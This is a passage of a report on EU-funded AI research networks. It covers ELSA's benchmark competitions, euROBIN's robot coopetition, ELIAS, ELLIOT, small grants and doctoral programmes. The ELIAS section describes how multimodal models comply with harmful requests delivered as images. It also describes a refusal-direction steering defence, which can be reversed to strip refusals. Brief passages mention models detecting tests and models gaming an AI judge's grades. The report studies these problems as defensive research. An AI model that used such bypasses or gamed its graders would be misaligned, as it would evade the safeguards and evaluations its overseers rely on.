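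By May 2024 the competition had attracted 382 registrations from 21 countries but only 19 submissions, 13 in the first track and 6 in the second. Few people were skilled in both document analysis and privacy-preserving training, and even the baseline was hard to run on an ordinary computer. The organisers concluded that their starter kit of working code had been crucial. They suggested that future organisers add a track for consumer hardware and lend computing power to teams without it.

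### Detecting disguised Android malware

Machine-learning detectors usually recognise malicious apps well, but malware changes over time and its makers can disguise it. In *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues set up a test of how well detectors handle both problems, for a security conference in April 2025. Entrants trained their detectors on apps from 2017 to 2019, and the organisers tested them on apps from 2020 to 2022.

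According to *DeepTrust*, the winning team's paper (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025), the first track described each app by up to 1.46 million yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission or contains a certain web address. The simulated attacker knew these features and could change up to 100 of them. It could also query the detector without limit and see its confidence each time, but did not know the detector's inner workings. The winner was the detector that still caught the most malware after 100 changes.

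A detector also had to keep false alarms at or below 1%, or 50 of the 5,000 harmless test apps. Without this rule, a program that flagged every app as malicious would have won. The winning detector, DeepTrust, raised 49 false alarms. One of its component networks, used alone, caught more malware than DeepTrust when the attacker made 25 changes, but it would have raised 85 false alarms and failed to qualify.

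| Detector | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust (winner) | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| SecSVM (baseline) | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| SVM-CB | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| C-PCT | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| DREBIN (baseline) | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% |

DeepTrust uses two neural networks trained in different ways. If the first network is confident that an app is malicious, its verdict is final. Otherwise the second network examines the app, and some cases then go back to the first. The attacker sees only the final score and cannot tell which network produced it, so a change that fools one network may not help against the other.

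Under the strongest attack, DeepTrust caught nearly four times as much malware as the next-best detector, but it still missed four out of five malicious apps. It also has no proof of robustness, so it may belong to the arms race that ELSA's founders wanted to escape. Its advantage depends partly on confusing the attacker, and the organisers did not design their attack to target its arrangement of networks.

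In the second track, the attacker knew nothing about the detector and had to alter the app files themselves while keeping the apps working. C-PCT had the best official result, catching 35.8% of the malware. DeepTrust was not an official entrant in this track, but its developers report that it caught 77.7% when the attacker could make up to 100 changes. With the same limit in the first track, it caught a fifth of the malware, so its performance depended on what the attacker knew and could alter.

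The third track measured how well detectors coped with the natural evolution of malware over four test periods. DREBIN, a method from 2014 and the weakest detector under the first track's strongest attack, came first with 0.793 out of 1, just ahead of DeepTrust with 0.782.

The labels make the task somewhat easier than real detection. According to *DroidBreaker* (2026), ELSA's dataset counts an app as harmless if no antivirus program on the scanning service VirusTotal flags it, and as malicious if more than ten do. This leaves out apps flagged by one to ten programs, which are probably the hardest to judge.

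### BRAVO: scoring perception in driving

The 2024 BRAVO challenge tested software that labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The organisers worked at Valeo, the car-parts company that co-leads ELSA's driving use case. For the test images, they used both real photographs of fog, night, rain, snow and unusual objects and street scenes to which they had added raindrops, glare, strange objects or odd backgrounds.

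A car needs to know when its perception may be wrong, so BRAVO scores confidence as well as accuracy. Six measures cover ordinary pixels, and the winning entry from Eindhoven University of Technology shows how they work:

| Measure | Winner's result | Value used in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between predicted and true areas | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| Gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy | 2.0 | 98.0 |
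| How well confidence ranks correct pixels above wrong ones | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Wrong pixels accepted when the system accepts 95% of correct ones | 38.8 | 61.2 |
| How well high confidence picks out correct pixels | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| How well low confidence picks out wrong pixels | 40.0 | 40.0 |

For the second and fourth measures, lower results are better, so the organisers subtract them from 100. They then take the harmonic mean, which is the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

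6 / (1/76.7 + 1/98.0 + 1/91.4 + 1/61.2 + 1/99.4 + 1/40.0) = 70.1

The official figure is 69.8, and the small difference probably comes from averaging over the test sets in a different order. The harmonic mean is lower than the ordinary average of 77.8 because it gives more weight to poor results, here the 40.0.

Three further measures cover unfamiliar objects. The winner scored 81.7, 97.7 and 87.1 on them, and its official score for this part was 88.1. The final BRAVO index is the harmonic mean of the scores for the two parts, which for the winner is 2 / (1/69.8 + 1/88.1), or 77.9.

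This method penalises a system that does well on only one part. PhyFea, another entry, scored 66.3 on ordinary pixels, second only to the winner, but 22.5 on unfamiliar objects. An ordinary average would have given it 44.4, but its index was 33.6, below all three baselines in its track.

The index also obscures trade-offs that matter to a car company. The Eindhoven team tried a version with a more elaborate final stage, which labelled ordinary pixels slightly more accurately and detected unfamiliar objects much better. When set to catch 95% of the pixels belonging to such objects, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of ordinary pixels, compared with 12.9% for the winning version. The more elaborate version scored only 64.5 on the index because its confidence on ordinary pixels was less reliable, but an engineer worried mainly about debris on the road might reasonably prefer it.

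One of the six measures, how well a model picks out its own errors, can rank a worse system higher. A much less accurate model scored 54.7 on it, compared with the winner's 40.0. The team suggests that an accurate model's errors may be harder to find because there are fewer of them.

Entrants in a second track could train on more datasets, but this did not help. The best entry reached 62.6, and the two methods that appeared in both tracks scored slightly lower with the extra data. The starting model mattered far more. The winner built on DINOv2, a vision model that Meta had trained on a huge collection of images. The smallest version of DINOv2 gave an index of 69.9, while a model of similar size trained on a standard collection gave 54.1. As with RINE, a European team got its robustness largely by adapting an American company's model.

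### The D3 deepfake dataset

The organisers of the deepfake competition began with 650,000 generated images, all from one version of Stable Diffusion. *Contrasting Deepfakes Diffusion via Contrastive Learning and Global-Local Similarities* (Baraldi, Cocchi and colleagues, 2024) introduced D3, a larger dataset from the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia and the company Leonardo, the two leaders of ELSA's multimedia use case. D3 pairs each of 2.3 million real images with four fakes from different generators. The researchers varied the size and file format of the fakes so that a detector could not rely on either.

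They also built a harder test from 4,800 real images, each with fakes from 12 generators, eight of which do not appear in the training data. Their detector, CoDE, recognised 94.7% of the fakes on average. This figure excludes the real images, so it does not measure how often CoDE would mistake a real photograph for a fake.

D3 made it possible to train a small, fast detector from scratch instead of adapting CLIP. But the dataset will become outdated quickly, because its training images come from only four generators, three of them versions of Stable Diffusion. The rival NTIRE benchmark covered 42 generators by 2026.

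### Who used the benchmarks

In slides about the network, Angelov calls the benchmarking platform "internationally successful". The competitions attracted entrants from well beyond the consortium. Teams from the United States, Japan and India with no connection to the organisers took all four top places in the invoice competition. The malware winners came from a Spanish research institute and had Spanish funding. BRAVO drew entrants from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and McGill University in Canada, as well as from ETH Zurich, an ELSA member.

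However, there were few serious entrants. BRAVO's "nearly 100 submissions" included many versions of the same systems, and the results list the best entry from each team, four in one track and three in the other. In the malware competition's first track, only three methods competed with the two baselines. Competitions this small can reveal good ideas, but winning one is weak evidence that a method is the best available.

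Later papers have used some of the data. *DroidBreaker*, from June 2026, uses ELSA's malware dataset and an older one to test attacks. Tobaben and colleagues cite two papers, one in privacy research and one in document analysis, as evidence that the invoice competition had an effect. Josep Lladós, one of the competition's organisers, co-wrote the document analysis paper, so it is weaker evidence of outside interest.

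It is unclear who has maintained the platform since ELSA's grant ended on 31 August 2026. ELLIS Freiburg invites researchers to register and enter the competitions, but its page is undated. According to ELLIS's *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, entrants evaluate their detectors with code that the organisers provide, so other researchers could continue that competition without the platform if they had copies of the data and code. But the invoice competition uses a secret test set, so nobody can produce a comparable new score unless the organisers keep a server running or publish the answers.

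### Comparison with safety tests for general-purpose models

ELSA's benchmarks mostly have clear right answers, such as whether an app is malicious or what an invoice's total is. Safety tests of general-purpose models often lack such answers. Testers may give a model tools and a long task, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, to find out what it could do if misused. They also have to allow for the model recognising the test, a problem ELSA's organisers did not face with malware detectors.

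In 2024, ELSA researchers helped to run a competition on defences for language models and published the resulting dataset.

Some of the methods also apply to the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests to chatbots. As with a malware detector, a filter that blocks everything stops every threat but is useless, so a fair test needs a limit on false alarms, such as the malware competition's 1%. It also needs an attacker who can keep trying and adapt to the filter's responses.

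Many of the newer tests require evaluators to run the model themselves, often with its safeguards switched off, and watch what it does over many steps, so uploading a file of predictions would not be enough. For the most capable models, this requires the developer's cooperation and far more computing power than training a detector, which a university can do on a few graphics cards.

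## The Horizon Europe networks on robotics, sustainability, edge devices and foundation models

ELSA has four sister networks under Horizon Europe: euROBIN, ELIAS, ENFIELD and dAIEDGE. A later and larger project, ELLIOT, is building general-purpose models. All five do some safety-related work, though the amount varies widely.

### euROBIN and the coopetition

euROBIN's researchers want to transfer skills from one robot to another. A program that lets one robot open a drawer often fails on a robot with a different arm, camera or control system, so laboratories keep writing the same software again. In 2023 eight teams met in Seville and delivered a parcel using flying, outdoor and household robots.

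The network then developed the "coopetition", a contest in which teams score for their own robots' performance and also when other teams reuse their work. Serra, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability Through Cooperative Competitions*, explain the rules. In the months before the event, teams upload modules to an online marketplace. A module can be software, hardware or data, such as a digital model of a kitchen. At the event, each task consists of milestones, such as opening a dishwasher. The score for a completed milestone is

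l × (b × (1 + q/50) − p)

- *b* is the base score.
- *q* is a quality mark from 0 to 10, so good work can add up to 20%.
- *p* is the penalty for behaviour such as hitting furniture.
- *l* is between 0 and 1, and is lower if the team makes the job easier, for example by steering the robot remotely.

If the robot used another team's module, the result is multiplied by ten. The module's developers then receive 25% of it as a royalty.

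In an invented example, opening the dishwasher has a base score of 100. A robot does it without human help, so *l* is 1, and gets 5 for quality, which raises the score to 110. The robot hits the counter once, and the penalty of 20 lowers the score to 90. If the team wrote all the software itself, it earns those 90 points. If the robot found the door handle with another team's module, the milestone is worth 900 points. The team then keeps 675 and the module's developer gets 225, more than twice what the team would have earned using only its own software.

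These rules reward sharing software far more than avoiding collisions. In this example, a robot that used only its own team's software and hit nothing would earn 110 points, while one with a borrowed module could hit the counter four times and still earn 225. Teams that have borrowed a module still have a reason to be careful, because each collision takes 150 points off their score.

### What the robots did in Nancy

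The first coopetition took place in Nancy, France, in November 2024, with 15 teams in three leagues for industrial, household and outdoor robots. The coordinator, DLR (2024), counted 150 experts and 20 robots. The teams had uploaded 90 modules. Before the event, the industrial teams had exchanged modules only among themselves, but by the end, modules had passed between all three leagues. Of the 16 respondents to a questionnaire, 11 reported using other people's modules.

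The teams mostly reused modules that were easy to install, such as maps, furniture models, and object recognition and speech software. They seldom reused the low-level software that controls a robot's movements, which depends heavily on the hardware. The rules gave the same bonus for both. Teams declared their own use of modules, which was hard to audit, so Serra and colleagues recommend automatic logging.

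In the household league, robots generally found their way around and understood spoken commands. They had trouble with cabinets, drawers and dishwashers, even in the kitchen their team had chosen, and did worse in unfamiliar kitchens or when objects were partly hidden. Few robots handled objects without human help, and the scoring may sometimes have favoured remote control.

This is useful evidence of how robots perform outside the laboratory, but only the penalties in the score directly concerned safety. The organisers did not test whether a borrowed module was as safe on its new robot as on the original. Software that moves a light arm safely could injure someone when it controls a heavier one, and a fault in a popular module would affect every team that uses it.

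### ELIAS and harmful images

ELIAS's researchers study how AI can help with sustainability and how AI itself can become more sustainable. *EU Horizon Europe Projects*, a page by ELLIS Alicante, one of the network's 32 partners, lists climate modelling, energy and urban planning under the first question. The second covers discrimination and individual rights as well as AI's carbon footprint, so sustainability here includes avoiding social harm. ELLIS Alicante works on fairness, privacy, energy-efficient training and how people respond to AI recommendations. Its recent publications include a study of how a person's attractiveness affects the judgments of multimodal models, which process images as well as text.

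Nicu Sebe of the University of Trento, who coordinates ELIAS, has also worked on a more direct safety problem, which is that multimodal models may refuse a harmful written request but comply when the harmful content is in a picture. This happens because developers usually use text to train these models to refuse harmful requests, as harmful images are harder to collect. The research is part of his group's wider work on multimodal models, so it reflects the expertise available to ELIAS more than the network's original aims.

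*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) fixed part of this without further training. A model turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for harmful text prompts that the model refused, then subtracted the average for harmless prompts that it answered. The difference is a "refusal direction", and pushing the activations in that direction makes the model more likely to refuse.

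The direction also worked for images, but harmless images often leaned towards refusal too. At one layer of Google's Gemma 3, the push made the model refuse 96.4% of harmless images. The team corrected for this by subtracting the average activations for randomly coloured images. The final method pushes only inputs that still lean towards refusal, and limits the size of the push.

| Model | Harmful images refused before | Harmful images refused after | Harmless images refused after |
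|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 14.2% | 78.5% | 2.2% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 11.2% | 70.4% | 10.3% |
| Molmo2 | 0.2% | 68.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.9% | 51.1% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 18.2% | 43.3% | 1.3% |

Before the change, all five models refused at most 0.5% of harmless images. The method also increased refusals of harmful videos, from 28.8% to 88.2% for Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% for InternVL 3.5. It also lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 50.8% to 38.2%, although the other four models lost nothing on that test.

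Anyone who can change a model's activations can also push them in the opposite direction. D'Incà and colleagues cite earlier research in which suppressing the refusal direction removed a model's refusals. A safeguard that works by changing activations is therefore much weaker in a model that people can download and modify.

### ENFIELD and dAIEDGE

dAIEDGE's researchers work on running AI on devices with little memory or power, such as cameras and sensors, instead of in a distant data centre. ENFIELD's want AI that is trustworthy and uses little energy. The European Commission describes euROBIN's competitions in its overview of the networks but gives no research result from ENFIELD or dAIEDGE. The case for them as safety projects therefore rests on the problems they chose.

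Running AI on the device can protect privacy, as with AI4Media's photo app, and works without an internet connection, but engineers usually have to shrink a model to fit the device. A network with 100 million parameters takes up 400 megabytes at 32 bits per parameter, and 100 megabytes if engineers round them to 8 bits.

Rounding changes some of the model's answers. If it changes one in 1,000 and the model classifies ten camera images a second, the small model's answers would differ from the original's 36 times an hour. Average accuracy might hardly change, but the differences could be concentrated in rare and dangerous situations, such as a pedestrian crossing at dusk. Engineers would also need a new robustness certificate for the small model.

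ENFIELD's two aims can also conflict. Randomised smoothing, the certification method ELSA's researchers used, classifies many noisy copies of an image. With 100 copies, it needs about 100 times as much computation as a single classification, which may be too much for a battery-powered device. Research on guarantees that need less computation would serve both aims.

### ELLIOT's plan for general-purpose models

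ELLIOT runs from July 2025 to June 2029, with 30 partners and EUR 25 million, more than three times ELSA's EU grant. It is not formally a network of excellence. Adra, the European AI, Data and Robotics Association, lists ten on its map of the field, and ELLIOT is not among them. Of the projects in this group, ELLIOT comes closest to frontier AI safety, because its researchers plan to build general-purpose models themselves.

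The models will learn from text, images, video, audio and sensor data, and partners will adapt them for uses such as driving, robotics and fact-checking. According to CORDIS's *Developing open multimodal foundation models for real-world, data-rich applications*, the models should work with noisy data and in conditions not covered by their training.

Robustness here means coping with ordinary change, such as fog on a road, whereas much of ELSA's research was about attackers. According to CISPA's *ELLIOT* (2025), ELLIOT's plans also cover security, fairness, privacy, explainability and the effects of EU regulation.

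For evaluation, ELLIOT's *Project overview* promises open benchmarks with "multimodal judges", AI models that grade the output of other models. The researchers will use the grades to improve the models. Automatic grading saves a lot of work, since a person who needed three minutes to check a description of a video would take 500 hours to check 10,000. But the judge's mistakes can affect the training. If it gives higher grades to long, confident descriptions, a model trained on those grades will learn to write them whether or not they are accurate, and its grades from the same judge will rise. To detect this, ELLIOT would need some tests graded by people or by a judge not used in training.

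ELLIOT also plans to use unlearning to reduce the influence of outdated or biased training data after a model has learned from it. Frontier safety researchers study similar methods for removing dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, so the work could also be useful to them.

ELLIS Alicante, also a partner in ELLIOT, is responsible for safeguards against accidents and misuse. Neither the project's official objective nor its published action plan mentions testing models for dangerous capabilities, or checking whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. This omission matters little while the models are small, but it would become serious if ELLIOT achieved its aim of building powerful general-purpose models.

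Openness makes testing before release more important. ELLIOT intends to publish its models, data and training methods, so outsiders can look for the cause of a problem in the data and retrain the model without that data. But users could remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can still add a filter or withdraw the model after discovering a danger.

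### From ELSA to ELLIOT

Mario Fritz, ELSA's lead scientist, is the clearest personal link between the two projects. He is also a principal investigator in ELLIOT, where his role covers the whole development of the models, including fairness and security. ELLIS's *New EU Project ELLIOT Aims to Advance Multimodal Generalist Foundation Models* (2025) shows that both projects include CISPA, ETH Zurich, Valeo, the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona and the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia. The last three helped to lead ELSA's use cases on driving, documents and deepfakes.

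ELLIOT has at least as strong a connection to AI4Media. Yiannis Kompatsiaris, who led that network, coordinates ELLIOT from the same Greek research centre. Because of its overlap with ELSA, ELLIOT can draw on people with experience of attacks and privacy, but the consortium's main job is to build models.

### What ELLIOT had produced by late 2026

ELLIOT's early output consists largely of research that it funded together with others. In January 2026 the project's website still described its summaries of results as "upcoming". Three papers show where some of the money went:

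- *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) presents open language models for use as a standard of comparison, including one with 1.7 billion parameters. A laboratory with a new dataset can train a similar model on it and see whether the results improve. Six of the researchers had funding from ELLIOT and from OpenEuroLLM, another EU project.
- *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) is about choosing training data for agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. Two of its researchers acknowledge ELLIOT along with six other public grants.
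- *Mind the Heads* (2026) deals with multimodal language models. The "alignment" in its title concerns the models' internal representations and has nothing to do with giving AI systems the right aims.

All three are mainly about building or comparing models, and none is the family of multimodal models that ELLIOT promised. Open reference models still help safety researchers at universities study how a behaviour develops during training. But a model with 1.7 billion parameters is too small to show most of the dangers that concern frontier safety researchers, so studying those dangers would also require access to much larger models.

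### Safety as one requirement among several

The differences between these projects and ELSA originate in the calls. Robustness and verifiability were only two of seven example qualities in the 2022 call, according to CORDIS, so applicants could build a strong bid around accuracy and versatility. In the robotics call, trustworthiness is last in a list of human factors, after interaction design and acceptability, according to CORDIS.

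A good reason to spread safety research across subjects in this way is that specialists know about problems a separate safety network might miss. Robotics engineers know how a robot arm can hurt someone, and specialists in small devices know how compression affects a model. But a requirement in a long list is easy to meet with a few papers on fairness or privacy, and the calls set no minimum share of the budget for safety.

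Applicants in 2022 also had to complement the existing networks. ELSA already covered safety and security, so applicants had good reason to propose something else, and ELSA remained the only network whose call was about safety.

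## Small grants, research visits and doctoral training

The networks also funded people outside their consortia. They used cascade funding to give small companies up to EUR 60,000 each to develop a product with a network's scientists, and they paid for researchers to visit laboratories in other countries.

| Scheme | Size of grant | Number funded | Selection | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAILOR Connectivity Fund | Costs of a visit or workshop | – | Scientific board, three deadlines a year | Visits of 1 to 12 months |
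| HumanE-AI-Net microprojects | – | Nearly 70 in 18 months | – | Typically 1 to 4 months |
| ELISE mobility fund | Up to EUR 2,500 | – | First come, first served | – |
| ELISE open calls | Up to EUR 60,000 | 32 | Competitive call | 6 months |
| AI4Media open calls | Up to EUR 50,000 | 20 | Two outside experts, then an interview | 9 or 12 months |
| ELSA industry calls | EUR 60,000 | 12 | Independent jury (second call) | 6 months |
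| ELSA mobility fund | Travel costs up to a cap | – | – | – |

### Research visits

TAILOR designed its Connectivity Fund to bring in laboratories from outside the network. According to TAILOR's *Connectivity Fund*, the money could pay for a researcher from a TAILOR laboratory to visit an outside laboratory, or for an outside researcher to visit a TAILOR laboratory, but not for student exchanges between two TAILOR laboratories. The fund also supported workshops, but only people from outside the network could claim their costs.

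Applicants for TAILOR research visits needed a research idea, proof that they were active in AI in Europe, and an invitation from the host. According to the *Call for applications* on Futurium, an EU discussion website, TAILOR wanted visits that would give young researchers experience in excellent laboratories and ideally also bring in outside expertise or link TAILOR with other European initiatives.

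The pandemic stopped travel for the first 18 of TAILOR's 48 months, according to CORDIS, so the fund started slowly. TAILOR's description of the fund gives no total for visits or spending, which makes it hard to tell whether the network caught up.

ELISE had a simpler scheme, which set aside EUR 605,000 for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers already in the network, first come, first served. At the maximum of EUR 2,500 each, the money would have covered 242 people. Over a six-month stay, the maximum grant works out to about EUR 417 a month, which helps with fares and some of the rent, but somebody else had to pay the visitor's salary.

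ELSA's mobility fund was open to doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and more senior scientists. Travellers paid first and claimed the money back within 20 days of the visit, according to the RAMD Competition's *Refund conditions*, a page for entrants to ELSA's malware competition. ELSA could reimburse only individuals, so a university could not claim on a student's behalf, which must have been awkward for students without savings. The fund also covered short trips, such as one to a doctoral symposium in Paris (EDS24's *EDS Mobility Grants*).

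*ELSA Mobility Grant for a research visit @ the University of Oxford!* (Orvalho, 2025) describes one of the longer visits, a stay from October to December 2025 with Marta Kwiatkowska, a computer scientist at Oxford, to work on automated verification for robots that use large language models. Verification means checking by computer whether a system meets stated requirements. The visit extended ELSA's interest in guarantees to language models, and it was possible only because ELSA ran for an extra year.

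ELLIS's *Mobility Programs* now lists the ELSA and ELISE schemes as concluded. ELLIOT still pays for visits, but only for research on its own subject, multimodal foundation models. ELIAS has put applications from most outsiders on hold.

### HumanE-AI-Net's microprojects

HumanE-AI-Net divided much of its research into microprojects. Two or more partners worked together on each, usually for one to four months, and had to produce something others could use, such as a paper, a dataset, a demonstration or a tutorial. Researchers from outside the consortium could join. The network started nearly 70 microprojects in its first 18 months, according to CORDIS. Two people working for three months would cost about EUR 37,500 at the postdoctoral salary assumed earlier, so a microproject was probably about the size of a small grant.

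Daniele and van Krieken's research on correcting a neural network's output with background knowledge involved one of these projects. Another team developed augmented-reality glasses that show surgeons images of a pancreatic tumour and the surrounding tissue during an operation (CORDIS's *Establishing a new era in human-AI collaboration*). Surgeons using such a system have to notice when the image is wrong, which is the oversight problem that HumanE-AI-Net set out to study. A team can build a prototype like this in a few months, but testing how surgeons react to its errors would probably take longer.

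### Open calls for companies and research groups

AI4Media kept the most detailed record of how it chose its projects. It divided EUR 1 million, a twelfth of its EU grant, between two calls. Almeida and Reis (2023), in *Analytics on the submitted proposals*, report that 117 applicants began a proposal for the first call, 60 submitted one and 48 met the formal conditions. Two outside experts scored each of the 48. AI4Media then interviewed the top 20 and funded ten, five for research and five for applications. The second call received 95 proposals, also for ten grants, so an applicant's chance of funding fell from one in six to about one in ten.

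The network paid in three instalments of 25%, 35% and 40%, each after one of its partners approved a progress report. A winner awarded the full EUR 50,000 therefore worked for three or four months before receiving the first EUR 12,500.

The projects ranged widely. One of the first ten was a music app that adapts to each listener's taste (AI4Media (2022)). At least six of the twenty dealt with disinformation, content moderation or privacy. In TRACES, for instance, a group at Sofia University worked on detecting human- and AI-written disinformation in a language with few digital resources. In CAMOUFLAGE, researchers at the Polytechnic University of Turin used image generators to make people in social media photographs unrecognisable (AI4Media (2023)).

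ELISE gave out the most money. Each of its two calls offered 16 small companies up to EUR 60,000 each for six months' work with a scientific adviser, according to ELISE's *Guide for Applicants* and ELLIS's *ELISE has issued its first open call for SMEs and Start-ups* (2021). If all 32 received the maximum, the total was EUR 1.92 million, or 16% of ELISE's EU grant. ELISE's final report to the Commission (CORDIS, *Periodic Reporting for period 3*) gives the number of companies but not their names, so it is unclear how many worked on safety.

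Engel reports that ELSA funded twelve companies at EUR 60,000 each. This total of EUR 720,000 was about a tenth of its EU grant and just under half of the EUR 1.5 million it could pass on under the 20% limit. ELSA could have funded 13 more companies, unless the mobility fund also counted towards the limit.

The five winners of the first call were Algomo, OtCCT, QuantPi, Oasys Now and Sarus, according to CISPA's *Successful second ELSA General Assembly in Bowness-on-Windermere* (2024). CISPA describes all five as working on secure and trustworthy AI. Sarus, for example, makes software for analysing sensitive data without exposing individual records, which is close to ELSA's research on privacy. Antti Honkela, who leads that research, said he had learned a lot from the companies about using secure AI in practice.

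The link to safety is less obvious in the second call. ELSA wanted proposals "in the scope of safe and secure AI", according to a notice from AIRI, a research centre in Modena. An independent jury chose seven companies, four in health, two in construction and one in field robotics (ELSA's *Winners announced*). The announcement gives each company's industry but not the safety problem the company planned to solve. A health company might have worked on privacy, or might only have wanted help with machine learning.

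### What the small grants could achieve

Networks can award small grants quickly. AI4Media opened its first call on 1 September 2021, and the winners started work six months later. The second call took five months. The ICT-48 networks themselves started 14 months after their competition opened. A network could therefore have had new groups working on a response to ChatGPT by the following summer, much sooner than through a new EU call.

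The calls for small grants also reached people outside the consortia. AI4Media's first call drew 60 proposals from 22 countries, 40 of them from companies or other industrial applicants (AI4Media, 2023). ELSA's seven later winners came from seven countries, including Lithuania, Slovenia and Poland. For a small company, six months with an expert on privacy or robustness may be more useful than the grant money.

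EUR 60,000 is too little to build a team. At the rates assumed earlier, it would pay for three researchers for about three months each, or one for less than ten months, with nothing left for computing or travel. Each ELSA winner had also reached the cap per recipient, so even a company that did well could not get a second grant and had to find customers or another funder. Some may have done so, but the announcements describe the selection and the collaboration, not what the companies did two years later.

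Small-grant competitions are also expensive to run and enter. Experts wrote 230 evaluations of AI4Media's 115 eligible proposals. If each of the 155 submitted proposals took one person a week to write, applicants spent about three and a half working years in total. At a postdoctoral researcher's cost, they did over EUR 250,000 of work to compete for EUR 1 million.

ELSA's EUR 720,000 would have paid for nearly five three-year doctorates. These would have done more for long-term research capacity, but they would not have brought ELSA's methods to companies, which ELSA was also meant to do. In 2025, ELIAS also chose to fund companies, with grants of up to EUR 60,000 (ELLIS, *ELIAS 1st Open Call*, 2025).

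### The International AI Doctoral Academy

The four ICT-48 networks and VISION founded the International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA) to share courses for doctoral students. It opened in November 2021 with 67 members, 50 of them universities and the rest research institutes and companies, according to Pitas's *International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA)* (2021). A university with no specialist in AI law, for example, could send its students to another member's course.

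AIDA offers short courses and seasonal schools, as well as semester courses that are open only to AIDA students (AI4AGRI's *AIDA a European initiative aimed at promoting PhD level AI education* (2024)). Its members' lecturers provide most of the teaching. In a call for courses for autumn 2025, AIDA invited lecturers to create new courses or open existing ones, preferably lasting 5 to 16 hours, and offered to advertise them for free. The networks supported AIDA during their grants, but this arrangement leaves the universities to pay for much of the teaching.

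Pitas's figures are for institutions. A student total would be hard to interpret because lecturers can open their courses to students anywhere in the world, so the total would combine people who attended one online lecture with people who took a whole semester.

AIDA was still running two years after the ICT-48 grants ended. It held a five-day summer school with the University of Debrecen in Hungary in August 2026 (University of Debrecen, *AIDA AICET 2026 Call for Participation*). Its low costs probably helped it to survive. Not all of its teaching is at research level. One course in October 2025 was a single day on the fundamentals of deep learning (Efi P, 2025, *Join the new AIDA online short course*). This is useful to beginners, but becoming a safety researcher takes years of supervised research.

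### The ELLIS PhD programme

The ELLIS PhD programme, which began in 2020, lets candidates apply to many laboratories with a single application. Each student has two supervisors, normally in different European countries, and spends at least six months with the second. ELISE helped fund the programme until 2024, and ELSA and ELIAS also contributed, according to ELLIS (2024).

ELISE promised to recruit 200 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers and reports that it recruited 434. Universities, companies and other funders must have paid most of their salaries, because three years' pay at EUR 50,000 a year each would cost about EUR 65 million, more than five times ELISE's EU grant. Some of the students would surely have done a doctorate in Europe even without ELISE. ELISE contributed by supporting joint recruitment, exchanges and events, which a single university would find hard to organise.

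ELLIS has published figures for the last three rounds of open recruitment:

| Round | Registered | Completed an application | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | 3,160 | – | 120 |
| 2024/25 | about 3,200 | about 1,480 | 90 |
| 2025/26 | about 4,500 | 2,111 | 121 |

The middle figure of 1,480 is an estimate. ELLIS (2026) reports that completed applications rose by 43% to 2,111 in the latest round, which implies about 1,480 the year before. About 6% of those applicants got a place. Supervisors can also nominate students who have already published at a leading conference, and 29 people joined this way in 2025, according to ELLIS's annual report.

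### How many students worked on safety

In slides from April 2026, Angelov gives ELSA's doctoral recruitment figures as 3,200 registrations and 1,500 applicants, over a third of them in ELSA's topics. These totals match the 2024/25 round of the whole ELLIS programme, for which ELLIS (2025) also reports about 3,200 registrations, so they are not specific to ELSA. ELSA's own topics would account for more than 500 of the applicants.

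Another slide gives "more than 300" applications in ELSA's topics. That is consistent with 500 but would be an odd way to describe it, so the lower figure may come from an earlier round. Registrations rose by about 60% in 2023/24, so there were roughly 1,975 the year before. If 46% of those people completed an application, as in 2024/25, and a third of the applicants chose ELSA's topics, there would have been about 300 applications in those topics. This is only a guess, because the slides do not date either figure.

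Far fewer students were admitted. If a third of the 90 people admitted in 2024/25 also chose ELSA's topics, that would be about 30 students. In the 2025/26 round, 22% of the 121 new students, or about 27, named robust and trustworthy machine learning as an interest. Students could name several interests, so some of these may write their theses on something else.

Even a few dozen students a year could matter in a small field. Alaa Anani, Marlon Tobaben and Jan Wehner, doctoral students whose research on certified explanations, private learning and open-ended agents appears earlier, won poster prizes at ELSA's 2024 assembly. Students outside ELSA's projects could also get some training at a summer school on trustworthy AI in Saarbrücken, which had 150 participants in 2025, according to ELLIS's annual report.

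The programme has continued since ELSA ended. ELIAS, ELLIOT and G-Research, a company that uses machine learning to trade on financial markets, supported the call for applications that ELLIS published in September 2026. G-Research will support 36 students between 2026 and 2028 (ELLIS, 2026). Of these, 24 will get help with a six-month exchange and 12 with three years of fees and living costs. Only students with a main supervisor in Paris, Tübingen, Munich or Amsterdam are eligible, so this money will do little for regions with fewer AI researchers.

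### Where the graduates went

By the end of 2025 the ELLIS programme had 437 current members but only 58 graduates, because most of its students had joined too recently to finish. ELLIS held its first alumni event in August 2026 and publishes interviews with some graduates in *Beyond the Thesis*, but these interviews cannot show what share of graduates stayed in Europe or in safety research.

Zhijing Jin is one graduate of the programme who stayed in safety research. Jin wrote a dissertation on causality in language processing, won an ELLIS award for it, and contributed to ELSA's 2025 paper on causality and trustworthy AI. In July 2025 ELLIS described Jin as working on AI safety and about to become an assistant professor at the University of Toronto in Canada.

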